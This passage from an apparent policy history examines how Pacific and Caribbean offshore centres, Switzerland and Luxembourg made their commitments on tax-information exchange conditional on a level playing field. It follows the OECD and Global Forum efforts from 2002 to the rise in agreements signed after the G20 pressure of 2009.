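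TrustNet, a local trust company, described the commitment differently to its clients. Its *Cook Islands To Be Removed from OECD List Of "Tax Havens"* (2002) said that all further negotiations were conditional on protection of the country's sovereignty, economic interests and fiscal autonomy, and on a level playing field "for all OECD members and committed jurisdictions". The government had "effectively reserved the right to withdraw", even after signing TIEAs, if it believed that others were not keeping to these terms. The starting dates for criminal and civil tax matters were the same as in the Bahamian commitment.

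If TrustNet described the condition accurately, it covered a narrower set of competitors than the Bahamian one. Singapore and Hong Kong were neither OECD members nor committed jurisdictions, so their secrecy would not have released the Cook Islands from its commitment. But the same article also referred to a level playing field "amongst all jurisdictions", which would include both. TrustNet earned its income from confidential trusts, so it had a strong incentive to emphasise ways out of the commitment. Still, its account is detailed, and it shows that an OECD announcement that mentions no condition is weak evidence that there was none.

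Prime Minister Robert Woonton promised in his letter to begin exchange "on a phased basis", according to Marianas Variety's *OECD rules may damage Cooks banking industry*. The government expected to lose some business. The offshore commissioner, Mathilda Urhle, said in the same report that it was "prepared to take a hit". She was worried about the foreign currency that the country's six trustee companies brought in.

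Inland Revenue's *Niue next to co-operate with OECD tax haven work* (2002) reported Niue's commitment on 16 April, with the same final date of 2005. Global Custodian reported that Samoa reached a last-minute agreement before the OECD published its list on 18 April. Neither report mentions a condition. Niue's government had already made the complaint behind such a condition. In 2001 its premier, Sani Lakatani, asked "what about Switzerland", and then named Luxembourg and Delaware. It is unclear whether he or his successors put this complaint into the commitment letter. Cullen, quoted by Scoop (2002), called the three commitments "a big step given their limited resources".

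Ties to New Zealand may explain why the Cook Islands, Niue and Samoa signed while Vanuatu, Nauru and the Marshall Islands did not. The complaint about competitors cannot explain the difference, because both groups had equal grounds for it. The Cook Islands and Niue govern themselves in free association with New Zealand, which administered Samoa until 1962. None of the three that held out had a comparable relationship with New Zealand. With only six cases, this could be a coincidence, and Australia's influence in Nauru and Vanuatu did not produce signatures there by the deadline.

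### Why three held out, and what brought them in

The list of 18 April named Andorra, Liechtenstein, Liberia, Monaco, Vanuatu, Nauru and the Marshall Islands. In *The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens*, Makhlouf (2002) said OECD members would base co-ordinated defensive measures on the list, though not before April 2003.

Vanuatu probably had the most to lose by signing. Van Fossen found that many of its Asian clients wanted companies with almost no reporting duties, and registrations of international companies had more than doubled between 1998 and 2000. He attributed the growth partly to publicity from international criticism, so being listed as a tax haven could also attract business to a centre selling privacy. Dwyer suggested that Vanuatu might also see no point in co-operating because a country without income tax does not need tax treaties.

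Vanuatu's finance minister, Sela Molisa, sent a commitment to the OECD on 7 May 2003, just after the earliest date for defensive measures. The timing suggests that the threat of these measures had some effect, but the letter required very little of Vanuatu. Rawlings quotes it as saying that exchange would take place under "bilaterally negotiated" agreements and in response to specific requests. Nobody could make such a request until Vanuatu signed an agreement, and by August 2009 it had signed none.

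Australia found another way to get the records. In 2008, accountants in Vanuatu challenged search warrants that local authorities had obtained to help an Australian tax investigation. They argued that tax evasion could not be a crime in a country with no income tax. The court rejected this because the suspected offences were fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, which were crimes in both countries. According to Mondaq, Australia could therefore use the existing law on criminal assistance, although that law would not have helped with an ordinary civil tax inquiry.

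The decisive pressure on Nauru was over money laundering. The country sold bank licences cheaply in the late 1990s and had about 400 offshore banks at its peak. According to Mondaq, it was accused of helping Russian criminals launder up to $70 billion, though nobody has firmly established that figure. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, blacklisted Nauru in 2000, two years before the OECD did. Nauru then revoked nearly all its bank licences. RNZ's *Nauru taken off OECD blacklist* (2003) reported Nauru's commitment to the OECD that December.

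With the banks gone, Nauru had few clients left to lose by promising openness, so even a mild sanction would have made it comply. We can therefore infer almost nothing from its signature about whether the OECD had met the demand for a level playing field.

The Marshall Islands' delay is harder to explain. The country had no offshore banking industry and appeared to have less at stake than Vanuatu, yet it held out until August 2007. It also depended heavily on the United States, which had given it hundreds of millions of dollars under a treaty of association. Mondaq suggested that this dependence limited how far the country could go in annoying Washington. But the pressure to sign came from the OECD, and the Marshall Islands had already signed a TIEA with the United States. The OECD's penalties would also have had little effect on a country with no offshore banks, so it may have seen no urgency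 in either signing or refusing.

When the Marshall Islands signed, the OECD noted that Liberia had left the list within the previous month and that only Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco remained. The shrinking list may have made refusal more conspicuous. The OECD's release mentions no concession on equal treatment, and the Marshall Islands is unlikely to have been waiting for Switzerland, since Switzerland still refused to exchange information in ordinary civil tax cases.

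The position in August 2009, mostly from Mondaq's review, shows how little the date of a promise had mattered:

| Centre | Promise to the OECD | Condition about competitors | Offshore business | TIEAs signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook Islands | March 2002 | Yes, according to TrustNet | Active | One, with New Zealand |
| Niue | April 2002 | None reported | Closed in 2006 | None |
| Samoa | April 2002 | None reported | Active | None |
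| Vanuatu | May 2003 | None in the passage Rawlings quoted | Active | None |
| Nauru | December 2003 | None reported | Largely closed | None |
| Marshall Islands | August 2007 | None reported | Largely closed | One, with the United States |

Niue had registered about 3,000 international companies, more than it had inhabitants. It abolished them all in 2006 under international pressure, including a US Treasury warning to American banks about transactions routed through the island. The only two TIEAs were those that the Cook Islands and the Marshall Islands had each signed with the country they most depended on. As with the Bahamas and the United States, a powerful partner could get an agreement from a centre that had not fulfilled its general promise to the OECD.

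### What practitioners told Rawlings

Between December 2002 and October 2004, Gregory Rawlings, a researcher at the Australian National University, interviewed 48 people in Australia, Andorra, Guernsey, France, Samoa and Singapore about the OECD's campaign. Most were lawyers or accountants, and the rest included regulators, legislators and fund managers. The interviews were semi-structured: he had set topics but let people raise what mattered to them.

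Most of the offshore professionals Rawlings spoke to said that a level playing field was fundamental and that the commitments ultimately depended on it. But his quotations on this point come from Guernsey, and he does not quote anyone in Samoa, the only Pacific haven he visited. His evidence is good on how offshore professionals understood the condition but thin on the Pacific. The professionals also had an interest in the answer, since they would have lost clients if the commitments had taken effect unconditionally.

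One unusually frank Guernsey interviewee expected that a global level playing field would "take a long time, if ever, to achieve", and said that in the meantime there were "still a lot of opportunities" for centres such as Guernsey. Based on the worked example above, we would expect this attitude even in a sincere centre. About 60 per cent of Rawlings's Guernsey respondents said the international campaigns were affecting their firms, mostly through the cost of checking clients' identities, but none thought their long-term business was in danger.

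A regulator from an OECD country, interviewed in Paris, said that taking part let the small centres meet the large economies once a year and "influence" the process from inside. The Cook Islands did better than most. Maoate co-chaired the Ottawa meeting of October 2003, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *OECD's Global Forum on Taxation* (2003).

Rawlings also doubted whether the promises were enforceable, since they were public letters or press releases, not treaties. Under the international law principle of estoppel, a state may not go back on a promise if another state has relied on it and would suffer from the change. New Zealand, for example, might have invoked estoppel if it had dropped a penalty because the Cook Islands promised to open its records. But the havens made their promises to the OECD as an organisation, and the legal scholar William Gilmore, whom Rawlings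 cites, thought it unclear whether estoppel applied. A written condition would weaken the case further, because a state could hardly claim to have relied on a promise that openly allowed for withdrawal.

### A price instead of parity

A level playing field would have protected the islands from losing clients to each other, but it would not have paid them for the work. Dwyer (2002) argued in *Information exchange and global economic regulation* that information would in practice flow one way, from the havens to OECD countries. He thought a small centre should ask for something in return, such as a full double taxation treaty, a share of the tax recovered, payment for the cost of gathering information, or the removal of existing measures against its companies.

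Dwyer had a good precedent in the OECD's treaties, which normally combined information exchange with tax relief. They also let a state refuse to provide information that its domestic law did not allow it to collect. Switzerland could therefore turn down a request about a bank account under an ordinary treaty, while the Cook Islands was expected to change its law to answer one. Dwyer's wider claim, that no country has any duty to help another collect taxes, is less persuasive. He treats a depositor's wish to hide income as a normal choice between legal systems, and gives little weight to the taxpayers at home who have to make up the lost revenue.

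Rich countries could also have paid the centres to close. Sharman was puzzled that they wouldn't offer the "tiny sums" this would have taken. Vanuatu's was the largest Pacific centre with good figures, and its $21 million of local spending in 2000 gives a rough idea of the scale, although it measures neither the government's revenue nor the owners' profits. Rich countries may have been reluctant partly because the clients could have moved, as Norfolk Island's did. A government paying Vanuatu to close would have wanted some assurance that Samoa and the Cook Islands were closing too.

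## The Global Forum tries to define a level playing field, 2003 to 2008

Most of the centres had promised openness on condition of a level playing field, but nobody had agreed what would count as one. The OECD accepted early on that it would have to help define it. After a meeting in St Lucia in April 2002, the Bahamas Financial Services Board reported that the OECD would work with the ITIO on "a framework for establishing a level playing field".

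A year later there was no framework, and the dates in the letters were approaching. Sears, the Bahamian attorney general, said in May 2003 that his government expected every OECD member and every competing non-member to have made the same commitments, "in scope and time frame", by the time the Bahamas had to act. According to Mondaq, he claimed that all the committed centres took this position. The Bahamian date for civil tax matters was 1 January 2006, so competitors had about two and a half years to match its commitments.

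### Ottawa, October 2003

Representatives of 40 governments met in Ottawa on 14 and 15 October 2003 as the Global Forum. Four OECD members (France, Ireland, Japan and the United States) and four offshore centres (the Cayman Islands, Gibraltar, Panama and Samoa) planned the meeting together. Stoll-Davey reports that ITIO members presented a proposal for levelling the playing field, and that both sides then acknowledged it was not level. According to the closing statement, which the Bahamas Financial Services Board published, "a global level playing field does not yet exist". The governments agreed to review the standards that financial centres actually applied, and to look for ways to involve significant centres that were not taking part.

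The OECD had thus conceded the factual premise of the centres' condition. A government with a letter like the Bahamas' could now cite a statement from a meeting co-chaired by the head of the OECD's fiscal committee as evidence that its promise had not yet taken effect.

The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, a Washington group that campaigns for tax competition, drew this conclusion at once. Its president announced that the OECD project had "hit a brick wall", according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Absence of Level Playing Field?* (2003). A week later the group released a study by Dan Mitchell of the Heritage Foundation. According to the summary in the Board's *Level Playing Field* (2003), the havens' commitments bound them only if all OECD nations accepted the same rules. The summary adds that the EU's savings tax directive might have met this condition, but had collapsed because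 the United States, Britain, Switzerland and Luxembourg would not share information.

The directive had not collapsed, since it came into force in July 2005. But the group's reasoning about the commitments was sound for a letter worded like the Bahamian one. The group also welcomed the result because it thought a level playing field based on information exchange would damage economic growth, so some of the condition's supporters hoped that nobody would ever meet it.

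### Berlin, June 2004: which centres, what standard, what date

The Ottawa meeting assigned the problem to a sub-group, which first met in February 2004. By 2005 its 18 members were ten offshore centres, including the Bahamas, the Cook Islands and Samoa, and eight OECD countries, including the United States and Germany. Switzerland, Luxembourg, Hong Kong and Singapore, the competitors that worried the offshore centres most, were not members and so had no part in drafting the terms.

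The Global Forum endorsed the sub-group's plan in Berlin on 3 and 4 June 2004. Countries would improve their own laws individually, negotiate agreements in pairs, and work collectively through the Forum on the level playing field. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Global Level Playing Field* (2004) lists three collective steps: review the practices of financial centres, assess whether they were converging, and bring in the significant centres that had stayed out. The plan was also meant to prevent centres from profiting by advertising that they were outside the process.

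The Berlin plan changed the role of the condition by having countries negotiate treaties while they were still levelling the field. The Bahamian letter had put parity among competitors before treaty negotiations. Germany's finance minister, Hans Eichel, urged the participants to move from "discussing the concept to taking action". But nothing in the board's account of the plan released the centres from their letters, and on a strict reading of its own letter, the Bahamas could have kept waiting for parity before negotiating.

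That account gives dates for the study but no date by which Switzerland or Singapore had to answer a request about a bank account. Participants would review each other's answers in mid-2005, the sub-group would write a factual report, and the Forum would meet again that autumn.

The Forum had more success with the standard. It used the model TIEA of 2002, which contained the duties of exchange the OECD had set for the havens in November 2001. In July 2004 the OECD's fiscal committee added two of these duties to Article 26 of its model tax treaty, the template for ordinary treaties between its members. They covered bank records and information that a country does not need for its own taxes. Dwyer had complained that Switzerland could refuse a request because of its secrecy law, and under the new text it would lose that right. However, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland entered reservations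 on the paragraph about banks, according to the OECD's *Improving Access to Bank Information for Tax Purposes* (2007).

G20 finance ministers endorsed the standard in November 2004 and said that centres which chose not to meet it should "not benefit from that choice". But the available penalties were weak. The OECD's 2004 progress report set out a procedure in which any member could propose co-ordinated defensive measures for the others to discuss, and each government could decide whether to apply them. A centre considering whether to open its records first could hardly count on 30 governments to punish the rivals that stayed closed.

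### Melbourne, November 2005

The next meeting took place in Melbourne on 15 and 16 November 2005, six weeks before the deadline for the havens' reforms. More than 130 representatives of 55 governments attended, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Global Forum Reports on Progress and Next Steps* (2005). They discussed a draft review of 81 countries and found "considerable progress". Some of the governments were there by invitation and had made no commitment, and according to a footnote in the draft, not all of them shared its views. Hong Kong and Macao endorsed the standards at the meeting, but Singapore did not until February 2009.

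In his opening address to the 2005 Global Forum on Taxation, the Australian treasurer assured guests that the aim was to share information and not to harmonise tax rates (Australian Treasury, 2005). *Treasurer Opens 2005 Global Forum on Taxation* (Australian Treasury, 2005) said the purpose was to raise standards and remove limitations such as "excessive bank secrecy".

Some of the Melbourne conclusions applied to OECD members as much as to the centres. Many countries still allowed bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, so no register shows the owner. In some countries, "political sub-divisions" controlled company law, which complicated access to ownership records. This description fits the United States and Delaware, although the text named no country. The Forum encouraged such countries to review their policies and report back at its next meeting.

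The centres also obtained two recommendations they had long wanted. The Forum encouraged countries to make sure that exchange agreements benefited both parties, and it asked governments that based their own blacklists on the OECD's list of June 2000 to take account of progress since then. OECD members could ignore both recommendations without consequence.

### What the 2006 assessment asked and found

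The Global Forum published the finished review, the OECD's *Tax Co-operation 2006* (2006), at the end of May 2006. It covered 82 economies: the OECD members, the centres the OECD had targeted, and others with large financial sectors, such as Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. All answered the same questionnaire about their position as of 31 December 2005, the deadline for the havens' reforms, and each could comment on a draft.

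The questions, which the Forum repeated in later years, covered four matters, as listed in the OECD's *Tax Co-operation 2007* (2007):

- the laws and agreements under which the country could exchange tax information;
- whether its authorities could get information from banks for this purpose;
- whether they could get ownership, identity and accounting records;
- whether such records existed for companies, trusts, partnerships and foundations.

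The Global Forum put the answers in tables by country, without grades or a ranking. The questionnaire covered law and administration, so the results don't show how many requests a country received or answered.

Both groups had gaps. The OECD reported that Cyprus, Hong Kong, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, none of them OECD members, would collect information for a foreign authority only if they needed it for their own taxes. A few economies exchanged information only in criminal cases, and others strictly limited access to bank records in civil ones. The European Commission welcomed the report as in line with its own policy (Agence Europe 2006), although three EU members had reservations about bank information.

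### The Commonwealth Secretariat's count

The assessment contained no totals, so the Commonwealth Secretariat commissioned an analysis of 25 of the 82 economies from Stoll-Davey. For each one she counted double tax treaties and TIEAs, and listed the legal obstacles to answering a request. Twelve of her cases are enough to see the pattern:

| Jurisdiction | Double tax treaties | TIEAs | Main legal limits |
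|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55 | 30 | Some states do not record companies' real owners |
| United Kingdom | 109 | 0 | Bearer shares; companies need not know their real owners |
| Switzerland | 68 | 0 | Exchange generally limited to tax fraud and the like |
| Luxembourg | 47 | 0 | Restricted access to bank records in civil cases |
| Singapore | 49 | 0 | Exchange only if Singapore needs the information itself |
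| Hong Kong | 2 | 0 | Same limit as Singapore |
| Mauritius | 30 | 0 | None noted |
| Cayman Islands | 0 | 1 | None noted |
| British Virgin Islands | 0 | 1 | None noted |
| Isle of Man | 1 | 0 | No fixed period for keeping some partnership records |
| Samoa | 0 | 0 | Criminal cases only; bearer shares |
| Vanuatu | 0 | 0 | Criminal cases only; bearer shares |

The ten OECD members in the full sample had an average of 74 double tax treaties. The eight ITIO members had fewer than six on average, and Barbados accounted for half of their total.

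Stoll-Davey thought that this gap itself made the playing field uneven. In her example, an investor's home country taxes foreign income at 25 per cent and gives no credit for tax paid abroad. If the investor puts money into a country that has a tax treaty with the home country, the treaty cuts the withholding tax there from 25 per cent to 5, and the investor keeps 70 of every 100 earned. Without a treaty, the investor keeps 50, and a TIEA would not change that. Her example works for a country with an ordinary income tax, such as St Lucia, but is less relevant to the Cayman Islands, which levied no income tax that a treaty could reduce.

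Her main finding was that OECD members' legal frameworks were not better overall than those of the small centres. Whether this is right depends on how much weight one gives to a missing agreement. She did not count the need for an international agreement as a limit on sharing information, because this is normal practice everywhere. The Cayman Islands therefore had no limits by her measure, although it had signed such an agreement only with the United States. On the other hand, a simple count of treaties overstates how much information Switzerland could exchange. Only two of its 68 treaties had what the OECD considered a broad exchange clause, and neither of those covered all tax matters.

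A Canadian tax inspector who suspected a particular account would probably have got nothing from either place. The Cayman authorities had the legal power to obtain the records but no agreement with Canada that allowed them to send them. Switzerland would have refused unless the case involved fraud as Swiss law defined it. An effective system needed both an agreement and access to the records, and very few pairs of OECD members and offshore centres had both.

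### How many agreements, and what became of the deadline

The assessment identified 46 TIEAs worldwide. The United States was a party to 30 of them, including 18 with places that the OECD had targeted in 2000. Even these had little to do with the OECD's campaign, because most of the American agreements came out of the Caribbean Basin Initiative, under which the United States offered economic benefits to countries that signed.

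By early 2004 there were 33 committed centres. If each had needed an agreement with each of the 30 OECD members, that would have meant 990 agreements. Some centres could use existing tax treaties instead, as Mauritius did, but the number of TIEAs at the end of 2005 was tiny by comparison.

A figure for the next three years is harder to give. The Isle of Man ratified TIEAs with the Netherlands and the United States. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Global Forum on Taxation* (2007) reports that the Forum's second assessment, in October 2007, recorded nearly 100 new arrangements in a year, but this figure covers all 82 economies and does not separate TIEAs from ordinary tax treaties. Much of the activity seems to have been outside the committed centres. The OECD listed 32 treaties and amendments, signed by July 2007, that contained the new clause on bank information or something similar.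 Only two involved a committed centre, Mauritius's with China and Malta's with Spain, and the second lifted bank secrecy only in cases of tax fraud. The list left out TIEAs, so it understates what the centres did. But the Bahamas still had only its agreement with the United States at the end of 2008, and most of the Pacific centres had none.

Many of the promises were still unfulfilled when the deadline of 31 December 2005 passed, and the centres seem to have suffered no collective penalty. The OECD's list of uncooperative havens kept shrinking. Samoa had no agreement and exchanged information only in criminal cases, but the OECD evidently did not add it to the list for this.

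Applying co-ordinated measures to havens would have been awkward for the OECD, because one of its own members was also in default. The OECD's 2006 update reported that 46 of the 47 suspect tax regimes in member countries had been abolished, amended or judged harmless. The exception was Luxembourg's regime for holding companies formed under a 1929 law, which the fiscal committee found harmful because Luxembourg did not exchange information effectively. Luxembourg abstained from the report. The committee proposed no penalty and considered its mandate fulfilled. Since the OECD had undertaken not to apply co-ordinated measures to havens before it applied them to members, its leniency towards Luxembourg also protected Samoa. Havens and members were treated equally in this respect, since none of them faced co-ordinated measures.

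### A fair demand or a licence to delay?

The ITIO and the Commonwealth Secretariat thought the centres had asked for something reasonable and the OECD's members had failed to provide it. Stoll-Davey concluded that the small countries' concerns had been justified from the start, and that these countries could generally meet the standards "uniformly applied" by OECD members. The ITIO added that few countries would want a TIEA without some economic benefit in return.

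Good evidence supports this view. Four OECD members had reserved the right to keep bank information from treaty partners. By early 2004, most of the committed centres had abolished bearer shares or made owners deposit them with a custodian, while Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland still allowed them at the end of 2005. The OECD itself said in 2007 that there could be no level playing field while "significant jurisdictions" were unwilling to apply the standards.

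However, the word "uniformly" makes the standard very weak. Twenty-six of the 30 members had accepted the paragraph on bank information without reservation. If only uniform standards count, the four that objected decide what everyone else may ask for, a weakness the Bahamian condition shared.

Tax justice campaigners and high-tax governments had reason to see the condition as a way to delay. A centre could attend every meeting and answer every questionnaire without signing anything, and still keep its clients. Each meeting ended with plans for another report, and the centres held a majority on the sub-group that drew up those plans. The OECD also complained that some treaty negotiations had stalled because partners would not accept the new Article 26, though it did not name the partners. Bearer-share reform was a fairly small concession for a centre, because foreign tax authorities received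 no names until there was an agreement.

But an agreement needs two signatures, and several high-tax governments, including those of Britain, Japan and Italy, had no TIEAs at the end of 2005. Britain's lack of them is the oddest, since it was responsible for the treaty obligations of the Cayman Islands, Jersey and its other territories. It may have asked for agreements and been refused, or it may have had other priorities.

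The EU's savings directive doesn't fit either view well. From July 2005, the Cayman Islands, Anguilla, Montserrat and Aruba sent EU governments automatic reports on interest paid to their residents. Switzerland and Luxembourg withheld tax instead and did not disclose account holders' names. The four small territories had therefore accepted a heavier duty than the rivals they complained about. As British and Dutch dependencies, they probably had little choice, but their example suggests that a financial centre could accept such a duty before its rivals did if someone pressed it hard enough.

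The EU had also made its directive conditional on its competitors, but its condition could be met because it named them as Switzerland, Liechtenstein, San Marino, Monaco and Andorra. All five signed, though the EU met its condition partly by lowering the standard, since it had to accept a withholding tax as equivalent to providing information.

The signatures rule out the simplest version of each view. Many centres had agreements with the United States while Switzerland stayed closed, so parity was not an absolute requirement for them. Nor were they all refusing to sign anything they could avoid. The Isle of Man's agreement with the Netherlands came in a package with other economic measures, which suggests that at least one centre would sign without waiting for Switzerland if it got enough in return.

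We cannot tell from the signatures what most of the centres wanted. In the worked example about the Bahamas, a sincere centre and a free-riding one behave identically as long as their rivals stay secret, and Switzerland, Luxembourg and Singapore all stayed secret until 2009. They gave way that spring in what Private Banker International called a "stampede" to avoid a G20 blacklist. The rivals' secrecy and the consequences of refusing therefore changed within weeks of each other, which makes the later signatures hard to interpret too. We would learn much more from a record of which governments had asked which centres for an agreement before 2009, what they offered and what answer they got than from the number of agreements signed.

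## Switzerland and Luxembourg set the same condition, and give it up

While the Global Forum was compiling its tables, Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg had their own level-playing-field condition in EU law. It specified the competitors, the standard they had to meet and the body that would judge them, all of which the Bahamian letter had left open. Even so, it let the three countries wait almost indefinitely.

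### The Savings Directive of 2003

EU governments had argued since the 1960s about how to tax interest that a resident of one member state earned in another. Hakelberg (2014), in *The Power Politics of International Tax Cooperation*, describes how proposals for a common withholding tax failed in 1967 and 1989. A 1998 proposal let each state choose between a withholding tax and automatic exchange. Britain, Austria and Luxembourg insisted that financial centres outside the EU co-operate too, but Britain then came to support automatic exchange because it thought a withholding tax would harm its banks more. That isolated Luxembourg and Austria, which agreed to the directive in return for an exemption. Belgium also took the exemption, mainly because its capital market was closely tied to Luxembourg's.

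The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2003/48/EC* (2003) covered only interest paid to individuals. If a French bank paid interest to a Spanish resident, it had to report the depositor's identity and residence to the French tax authority, which passed the details to Spain automatically. Hakelberg points out that an investor could escape the directive by buying shares instead of bonds or by holding the account through a company.

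Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could withhold tax instead, at 15 per cent at first, 20 per cent from 2008 and 35 per cent from 2011. They kept a quarter of the revenue and sent the rest to the depositor's home country. A German who earned €1,000 of interest in Luxembourg in 2006 would have paid €150, of which Germany would have received €112.50. But Germany would not have learned his name, and he would probably have owed more than €150 in tax at home.

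### What would end the exemption

The directive's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption. One is unspecified "structural differences". The other is equal treatment, under which the three members should not have to report names until Switzerland, Liechtenstein, San Marino, Monaco and Andorra at least answered requests.

Article 10, as adopted by the Council of the European Union, made this precise. The exemption would run until the end of the first full fiscal year after the later of two dates:

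- The date when an agreement between the European Community and the last of those five states entered into force. The Council had to approve it unanimously. Each of the five would exchange information on request about interest paid to EU residents, as defined in the OECD's model TIEA of 18 April 2002, and would apply the withholding tax at the same time.
- The date when the Council agreed unanimously that the United States "is committed to exchange of information upon request", by the same OECD definition, about interest paid from the United States to EU residents.

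If the last of the five agreements had entered into force in June 2010 and the Council had accepted the American commitment in March 2011, the first full fiscal year after that would have been 2012. Luxembourg would then have started reporting names for 2013.

The Bahamian letter left it unclear whether a competitor had to change its law or only sign something. Article 10 required an agreement in force from Switzerland but only a commitment from the United States.

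The clause required less of competitors than the Bahamas did in one respect. Once it took effect, Luxembourg would have to report every EU depositor automatically, while Switzerland would only have to answer requests. That would not have counted as "equivalent" under the Bahamian formula. Luxembourg may have accepted these unequal terms because it did not expect Switzerland and the United States to meet them soon.

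Luxembourg also had a say in whether the other countries met the conditions. Both decisions needed unanimity in the Council, so Luxembourg or Austria could block the agreement that would end its own exemption. The two governments later did something close to this. According to International Tax Review's *EC's Semeta is right to demand better European tax cooperation*, they held up the European Commission's mandate to negotiate savings tax with non-EU countries. They were waiting for Switzerland, but the Commission could not start the talks without the mandate.

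Switzerland had little reason to go first. In 2004 it agreed to withhold tax, and to exchange information on request only for "tax fraud or the like". According to the European Commission (2004), a memorandum signed with that agreement recorded that the EU would hold discussions with other important financial centres. This was weaker than a condition, but it gave Switzerland a reason to ask what Singapore and Hong Kong were doing before it offered more. The Bahamas, in turn, was waiting for Switzerland and for the EU's arrangements on savings.

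### The starting date and the British islands

The directive's start date depended on a separate condition. Under Article 17 of the Council of the European Union's *Miscellaneous and Final Provisions*, members would apply the directive from 1 January 2005 provided that the same five states applied equivalent measures from that date. The Channel Islands, the Isle of Man and the members' Caribbean territories also had to take part, by automatic exchange or, during the transitional period, by withholding tax. If the Council could not agree that these conditions would be met, it had to choose a new date. The directive started in July 2005.

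The preamble lists the United States among the places to which capital might move, and calls it "necessary" for all the places on the list to start at the same time. Article 17 leaves out the United States, whose inclusion might have kept the directive from ever taking effect.

Speaking for the British government in 2002, Lord McIntosh of Haringey told the House of Lords that it wanted the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man to adopt the same measures as the draft directive. Another peer asked what would happen to the islands' economies if other regimes did not accept a similar package. Lord McIntosh replied that agreement to the directive was itself conditional on "sufficient reassurances" that key third countries would adopt equivalent measures (Hansard 2002). The islands would therefore benefit from a condition that the EU had set for itself.

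McIntosh also mentioned a penalty, a reserve power the government was taking to tax British companies on the profits of subsidiaries in places where harmful practices persisted. By June 2002 the authorities in Jersey and Guernsey had announced that they would recommend exchanging information on savings income. Hansard quotes Pierre Horsfall, a senior Jersey politician, as saying the effect on the island's economy was "likely to be negligible". He was defending his own decision and could assume that Switzerland would face similar rules, but his forecast was still much less alarming than the ones the Bahamas was making that year.

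### Four withdrawals in March 2009

Luxembourg was still defending its banking secrecy in the autumn of 2008. In *Declaration by Prime Minister Jean-Claude Juncker before the Chamber of Deputies*, Juncker (2008) explained that he had stayed away from an international meeting because its draft conclusions treated banking secrecy as the mark of a tax haven.

The financial crisis and a series of tax scandals had by then made secrecy harder to defend. In November, G20 leaders declared in Washington that failures to exchange tax information should be "vigorously addressed". France and Germany called for an international "sanctions mechanism", and the G20 was expected to reveal a list of tax havens at its London summit on 2 April 2009, according to RTÉ's *Luxembourg to ease banking secrecy*.

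The OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, described the threat in a letter of 13 March to Luxembourg's treasury minister, Luc Frieden (OECD 2009). Gurría assured him that no OECD member qualified as a tax haven. But some G20 members had asked the OECD about "non cooperative jurisdictions", and it had given them information on 5 March about each jurisdiction's progress. He warned of "hardening attitudes and mounting pressures to act", and said that twelve agreements meeting the OECD standard would be a good indicator of progress.

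Singapore endorsed the standard on 10 February. Hong Kong, Andorra and Liechtenstein had also announced changes by 12 March, according to an OECD statement of that date reproduced in the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Information Exchange* (2009). Belgium made its announcement on 12 March, Switzerland on 13 March, and Luxembourg later that day. Austria made a similar promise. All four of these OECD members withdrew their reservations on exchanging bank information.

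Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria conceded as little as possible. The Swiss government's *Switzerland to adopt OECD standard on administrative assistance in fiscal matters* (2009) promised information in individual cases after a "specific and justified request" and added that banking secrecy "remains intact". Luxembourg's Frieden wanted "clear proof" of suspected fraud, and Austria wanted "justified suspicion". Luxembourg and Austria also kept their withholding tax, because Switzerland's bilateral promises did not satisfy Article 10.

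On 2 April the OECD published its progress report, which the G20 leaders noted in their communiqué. The report listed 40 jurisdictions that had substantially implemented the standard, 38 that had committed to it but not yet implemented it, and four that had made no commitment (OECD, 2009). The second group, which the press called the grey list, contained Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium alongside 30 of the places the OECD had once identified as havens. Each now had to sign twelve agreements. Offshore centres had been asking since 2000 for OECD members to face the same test.

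China was in the top group, but a footnote excluded Hong Kong and Macao, which had committed to the standard. This conspicuous gap in the test kept both off the grey list, although Hong Kong was one of the competitors the Bahamas had named.

### Who dropped the condition, and how fast

The Bahamas dropped its condition in March 2009 because of its competitors' promises. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *The Bahamas on Track with Information Exchange Agreements* (2009) explains that all OECD countries and major financial centres had committed to the standard by the middle of that month. However, in the progress report of 2 April, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Singapore had no agreements that met the standard.

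By 29 July the Bahamas had opened negotiations with 14 countries. By the time South Florida Caribbean News published *Bahamas Concludes Tax Information Exchange Agreement (TIEA) Negotiations with 23 Countries*, it had finished negotiating with 23 countries and signed ten agreements, and it expected to have signed twelve before a deadline in March 2010. The G20 had said it was ready to use countermeasures against tax havens from that same month.

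The number of agreements grew elsewhere too. In April 2009, the 30 former havens in the grey group had 45 agreements in total, and 16 of them had none. The OECD's *Promoting Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2010) gives the later totals. These include both TIEAs and tax treaties that governments upgraded to the standard, except in the first row, which includes only TIEAs.

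| Period | Agreements | Rough monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the Washington summit, 15 November 2008 | 44 | Under 1 |
| From then to the London summit, 2 April 2009 | 21 | 5 |
| From then to the Pittsburgh summit, September 2009 | 164 | 28 |
| January to mid-August 2010 | 173 | 23 |

The 44 must leave out some older agreements, since the Global Forum had already counted 46 at the end of 2005, but the acceleration is too large for the omission to matter.

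By August 2010, 29 jurisdictions had moved into the top group, including Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium, as well as the Bahamas, Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, St Vincent and Samoa. Jersey and Guernsey had been there from the start. The Cook Islands, whose promise was also conditional according to TrustNet, had not reached twelve. Neither had Vanuatu, Nauru, Niue or the Marshall Islands.

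Samoa went from no agreements to at least twelve in 16 months, partly with the OECD's help. The OECD organised joint negotiations in the Caribbean and the Pacific so that several small governments could deal with several partners at once. These negotiations produced more than 100 agreements. Before 2009, the OECD could evidently have done much more about the Pacific's lack of staff.

Some of the agreements were of little use to tax inspectors, although they counted for as much as an agreement with Germany. Tax Research UK's *The TIEA programme is failing* (2009) counted 180 TIEAs by 10 November 2009 and found that 24 were between grey-list states. The OECD put the share at 12 per cent of agreements since November 2008. Two of the Bahamas' ten were with Monaco and San Marino, which had few residents to tax. Jersey and Guernsey had each signed seven in one week of October 2008, all with Nordic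 economies, including the Faroe Islands and Greenland.

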